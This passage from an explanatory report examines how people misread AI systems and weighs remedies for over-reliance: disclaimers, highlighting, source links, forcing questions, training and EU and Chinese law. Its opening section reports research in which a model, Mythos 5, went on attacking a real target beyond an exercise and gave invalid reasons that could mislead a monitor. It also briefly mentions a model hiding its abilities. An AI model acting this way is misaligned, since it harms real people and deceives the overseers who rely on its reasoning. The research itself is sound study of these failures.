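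In separate runs, the researchers asked the model about the target instead of letting it continue. After about four additions, most of its answers were that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. So the information changed its answers but not its actions. An explicit instruction not to attack had far more effect, although the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These results count strongly against the innocent explanation, but they don't rule it out. The replay was a simulation, and a model that noticed this could have correctly concluded that nobody would be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it so often suspected a simulation, but they think the problem was too small to undermine their main findings about Mythos 5. The model may also have taken the facts into account only when someone asked about them. In many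 runs where models attacked, their reasoning never mentioned possible harm to real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues prefer another human explanation, "motivated reasoning". They think Mythos 5's reasoning favoured conclusions that would let it finish the task. When asked whether the target was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the project's maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons they found supported the convenient answer. Mythos 5 also gave more of these reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

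This evidence is suggestive, but the target was real, and it is easier to find bad arguments for a false conclusion than for a true one. A model that assumed everything in an exercise was simulated would also make one-sided mistakes, though that assumption would not easily explain why Mythos 5 called the target simulated more often as the task went on. A stronger test would be a task that the model is allowed to complete only if the target is real. Its mistakes should then favour "real" if its reasoning is motivated, but still favour "simulated" if it is relying on a fixed assumption.

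The choice of explanation affects what an operator should do. An operator who believed the innocent explanation would have told the model the truth about its target and expected it to stop. A model's invalid reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate but similar incident at Anthropic, in which the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

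### Useful and misleading human readings

Explaining a model's behavior by human motives is useful if the explanation predicts something that a rival explanation does not, and if someone checks that prediction. The table applies this standard to four of the cases above.

| Human explanation | Rival explanation | What would separate them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim used language | He signed until he got a treat | Records of every sign and prompt | Mostly prompting and repetition |
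| A model hid its ability | It followed an instruction | Whether it does so without the instruction | The study did not test this |
| Insecure code made the Assistant malicious | It only learned to write bad code | The same code, written on request | No broad misbehaviour |
| Mythos 5 thought nobody real was affected | It would attack in any case | Information that the target was real | No fall in attacks |

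An observation that both explanations predict equally well supports neither of them, however often it occurs. In terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{human explanation})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{rival explanation})}$$

Suppose an agent makes more mistakes late in the day, after several failed attempts at a task. Its operator thinks it gets discouraged, while a colleague thinks the conversation has become too long. If a bad afternoon is 80% likely under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1, and ten more bad afternoons will not change the odds of one explanation against the other.

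The operator could instead compare short conversations with many failures to long ones with none. If the mistakes appear mainly in the long conversations, the colleague is probably right, and the operator should start new conversations more often rather than encourage the agent. If they appear mainly after failures, "discouraged" is a useful description of what the agent does, though the operator still won't know whether it feels anything.

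## What reduces misplaced trust

An operator can sometimes find out why an agent fails by comparing short conversations with long ones, but few people have time to test a tool they use all day. Researchers have looked for easier remedies, such as changing the model's text, showing where an answer is doubtful, or making people do something before they accept it. A good remedy stops people from accepting wrong outputs more often than it makes them reject right ones. Many studies measured only one of these effects, and some measured neither.

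### Making text less human-like

*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 kinds of change that might make a model's text seem less human. The researchers took some from earlier papers and found 15 more by asking 350 people in the United States to rewrite models' replies. The changes include removing "I", stating that the system is an AI, cutting pleasantries such as "Great!", and replacing "I'm ready!" with "Prepared for input."

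There is little evidence that these changes work. Only five of the 11 earlier papers that proposed some of them tested whether the changes reduced anthropomorphism. Cheng and colleagues collected the rewritten replies but didn't test how other people reacted to them. Cohn and colleagues and the Dutch study of a burning building did vary such wording in experiments, and found little or no effect on overall trust.

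A neutral style has better support. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people agreed with fewer wrong answers from a neutral chatbot than from a warm one. But they still rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm one. A neutral style therefore removes only some of the perceived warmth, and it may also make people less willing to accept correct answers.

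Telling users that they are talking to an AI may do little to reduce misplaced trust, because most chatbot users already know this. Freire and colleagues point out that people who know it may still respond to a system as if it had a human-like mind. Weizenbaum's secretary is an early example. In *CompanionSim* (2026), which tested companion-like behaviour in chatbots, statements that the chatbot was an AI lowered how much people liked it and their cognitive trust, meaning trust in its competence and reliability. This is some evidence that disclosure makes people more careful, but the study measured ratings, not whether people accepted wrong answers.

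A disclosure can also be worded in a way that makes the model seem human. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) sorted ChatGPT's replies into kinds of human-like behaviour. They classed "As an AI language model, I can understand that" as self-referential language, and "I don't have a personal name like a human, but" as a display of awareness. One person who rewrote replies for Cheng and colleagues changed "I was a young teenager" to "I was a young AI", which discloses that the speaker is an AI but still implies that it had a childhood.

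### Why impersonal text can still mislead

Some changes that make text less human-like also remove warnings. The table gives examples from the rewriting study. The last column is an inference, since nobody tested how the changes affected readers' trust.

| Change | Example | What a reader may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove self-evaluation | Delete "I am not designed to diagnose" | A warning about the system's limits |
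| Remove uncertainty | Delete "maybe" and "probably" from a guess about dog breeds | A sign that the answer is a guess |
| Remove unrequested information | Delete a reminder to wait for a thorough investigation | A qualification |
| Correct mistakes | Fix typing errors | A hint that other details may be wrong |

People made these changes because doubt and error seemed human to them. One participant thought that expressions of uncertainty suggested "an ability to feel doubt". The result can read less like a person's writing and more like a reference book. Participants sometimes added uncertainty, but mostly to opinions, such as a claim about the most influential singer. They tended to remove it from factual statements, where it would most help someone decide whether to check them.

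Impersonal explanations can also persuade people. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people and a fictitious model called Theta. Theta's published explanations give facts such as population figures, with no "I" or friendly remarks. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%.

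Removing human-like behaviour can increase trust. In *CompanionSim*, people trusted a chatbot less, and found it less human-like, when it made claims about its relationship with the user. Removing those claims might make people trust the chatbot more without making its answers more accurate.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* explains why changing a model's style has a limited effect. Reliance depends on how likely people think the model is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and how serious a mistake would be. A plainer style mostly affects the first, so it doesn't help someone who knows nothing about the subject and has ten minutes to finish a task.

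### The case for human-like design

Designers who remove human-like text also lose its benefits. Many participants in Cheng and colleagues' study found human-like replies easier, more natural and more entertaining to use, although many also worried that such replies could mislead or manipulate people. Karami and colleagues summarise claims that human-like behaviour makes technology more accessible to children, older adults and people with disabilities, and encourages people to follow instructions. Ferrario and colleagues add that it may help users who find formal interfaces intimidating, and that some writers defend it as supporting autonomy and recovery from trauma.

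These are mostly arguments rather than measured effects. Ferrario and colleagues report that Klein's meta-analysis of text chatbots found that human-like cues had a small positive effect on users' social responses, which include attitudes, rapport, trust and behaviour. The effect varied with the type of cue and the task. Rapport may keep a nervous user from giving up, but greater trust helps users only if the answers are reliable.

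Chatbot designers could keep the human-like phrases that help readers judge an answer and drop those that don't. For example, they could keep "I'm not sure, but" because it warns the reader, and drop "Amazing question!" because it gives no information about the answer.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful with advice from GPT-4o. Their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw the advice, and answered again. The researchers gave some people plain advice and changed it for the others:

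- A *disclaimer* at the end told people to verify the advice "as I may not have complete information about your context".
- *Highlighting* marked in red or pink the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- A *withheld answer* gave the argument or calculation without stating the conclusion.

The table shows how often people changed their answer to match the advice on the logic questions when their first answer differed from it.

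| Version | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Withheld answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and withholding the answer clearly reduced the use of wrong advice. They also seemed to reduce the use of right advice, though these drops could be due to chance. If they are real, the value of highlighting depends on how often the model is wrong. People who saw highlighting followed 18 fewer of every 100 pieces of wrong advice and 14 fewer of every 100 pieces of right advice. If *e* is the share of conflicting advice that is wrong, highlighting prevents more bad changes than good ones only when

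$$18e > 14(1 - e)$$

which means that *e* must be above about 44%. If the model is right in 90% of 1,000 disagreements, people would follow 18 fewer pieces of wrong advice and 126 fewer pieces of right advice. That could still be worthwhile for prescriptions, where one wrong change may do far more harm than a missed improvement.

The disclaimer was the only version that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. Because it appeared on every answer, it couldn't help people identify the wrong ones and could only have helped by making them judge the advice more carefully. Yet they spent about as long on the advice as people who saw plain advice. The improvement was also barely significant (*p* = 0.04), was one of 36 comparisons, and did not appear in the jar task. Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

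The jar task shows the drawback of withholding an answer more clearly. Participants had to finish the model's calculation themselves. Relative to their first attempt, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw plain advice. The share who moved at all towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards helpful advice also fell, from 91% to 67%.

People rated all three of these remedies as less helpful than plain advice, and the highlighted version as less accurate too. A company that judged the remedies by user satisfaction might drop them even if they prevented errors.

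### Links to sources

Links to sources let people check a particular answer instead of doubting every answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* compared answers with and without links and explanations. Theta, the AI system in the study, was right half the time. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches.

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
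|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.9 minutes |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.1 minutes |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.4 minutes |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.4 minutes |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. When the answers came with links, people accepted more right answers than wrong ones. Links are one of the few remedies that made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though they added about half a minute per wrong answer. Even with links, people got only about 53% of the questions right, barely better than guessing.

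Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers again, from 68% to 77%. People opened the links only slightly less often when they had an explanation, though an explanation may make checking seem unnecessary.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and 45 clicked in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People who clicked also spent about twice as long on each question. They chose to click, so they may have been more careful anyway. They still got most of the questions Theta got wrong wrong themselves, although the linked sources were generally accurate.

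Liao and Sundar avoided this problem by requiring some people to click a verification button before they could continue. A required click is most useful when the evidence is short and clearly relevant to the answer, which may not be true of three long web pages.

### Searching and asking again

An operator who is given no links can search the web. Yazan and colleagues gave all their participants a search button, but visiting ordinary websites did not predict more accurate answers, while consulting another AI tool did. This may be because the researchers took the wrong options from common misleading search results, so a quick search could easily lead someone to the chatbot's mistake. Participants also chose where to look, so the result doesn't show that a second AI is a better check than a search.

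Searching has had mixed results in other studies. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching for information about false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate the articles as true. They also describe the medical study by Kim and colleagues, in which web searches reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but people with access to the AI still did worse than people without it.

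Another common check is to ask the model whether it is sure. In a small study that preceded the Theta experiment, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again using suggested prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, so the extra conversation raised people's confidence more often than it changed their answers.

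### Deciding first and answering required questions

People who decide before they see advice have their own answer to compare it with. Bo and colleagues say this makes people think, even without any other remedy. All their participants decided first, so the experiment can't show how much it helps. It does show that deciding first isn't enough, because people who saw plain advice still switched to 56% of the wrong answers it suggested on the logic questions. Deciding first is also slow, as people spent longer on their first answer to those questions than on considering the advice.

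Deciding on an answer before seeing the agent's makes more sense for a diagnosis than for a 2,000-line program, since an operator who wrote the program first would not need the agent. The operator could instead write down beforehand what a correct result should look like, such as which files the agent should change. None of these studies tested that shorter version.

Designers can also make people answer questions before they accept an output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the steps in the plan. Another had to say how the outcome would change if a key step were different. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

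The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and the group that considered a changed step accepted the most. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, without making the work feel harder. However, neither group differed significantly from the people who had no questions to answer. In the paper's statistical model, which accounts for differences between people and tasks, people who looked for assumptions even had only about half the odds of a correct judgment, compared with people who had no questions.

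The experiment therefore doesn't establish that either kind of question is better than none. It also shows that users' opinions are a poor guide, because people found the question about a changed step more helpful even though it was associated with accepting more errors.

Earlier research on AI advice was more encouraging. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance by making people think before they accepted a recommendation, which worked better than explaining the recommendation. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. Employers might reasonably reserve such checks for decisions that are hard to reverse, since people who see them 50 times a day may start clicking through them, as they do with permission requests.

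### Training and feedback

A short lesson on how models work seems to make people more alert to contradictions, but not more sceptical in general. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who had watched the video about models as machines accepted 57% of Theta's self-contradictory answers, less than other participants did. But they accepted 87% of its consistent answers, about the same as everyone else.

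This greater alertness could not make people more accurate in that experiment, because the researchers had put contradictions in right and wrong answers equally often. In the earlier Theta study, contradictions arose naturally in 3 of the 12 wrong explanations and none of the 12 right ones. With those proportions, people who had watched the machine video would accept about

$$0.75 \times 87\% + 0.25 \times 57\% \approx 80\%$$

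of the wrong answers. The same calculation for all participants gives about 79%. A lesson that helps people only when an answer visibly contradicts itself will do little about wrong answers that look fine, and much longer training did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan.

Using a model can correct some impressions that people get from hearing about it. People who had watched the companion video rated models' cognitive abilities at 5.8 out of 7 if they had not yet used Theta, and 5.4 if they had. For the tool video, the ratings were 5.3 and 4.8. But Chen and colleagues don't show that these changes in belief led to better decisions.

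There is less evidence on whether telling operators about their own past mistakes helps. Participants in the earlier Theta study never learned which answers had been wrong, so they couldn't adjust. The closest test is the second trial with doctors, but it can't separate the effect of showing the model's general accuracy from that of rating each recommendation. An operator can use a model's general accuracy, such as 90%, to estimate how many errors to expect, and the ratings to help find them.

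### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's outputs automatically. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their outputs and stay aware of this bias. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious.

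Article 50 and most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

Article 14 sets no limit on how many wrong outputs an overseer may accept. A provider could warn overseers about automation bias and still not know whether they catch errors. The experiments suggest that awareness alone is a weak remedy, so the requirement that overseers be able to understand and override a system may matter more, provided they have time to do so.

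Draft rules published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in December 2025 are aimed more directly at human-like design. They cover AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Providers would have to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, remind them again if they show signs of dependence, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. The rules address attachment more than accuracy, and would do little for an operator who feels no attachment to an agent but approves its work without reading it.
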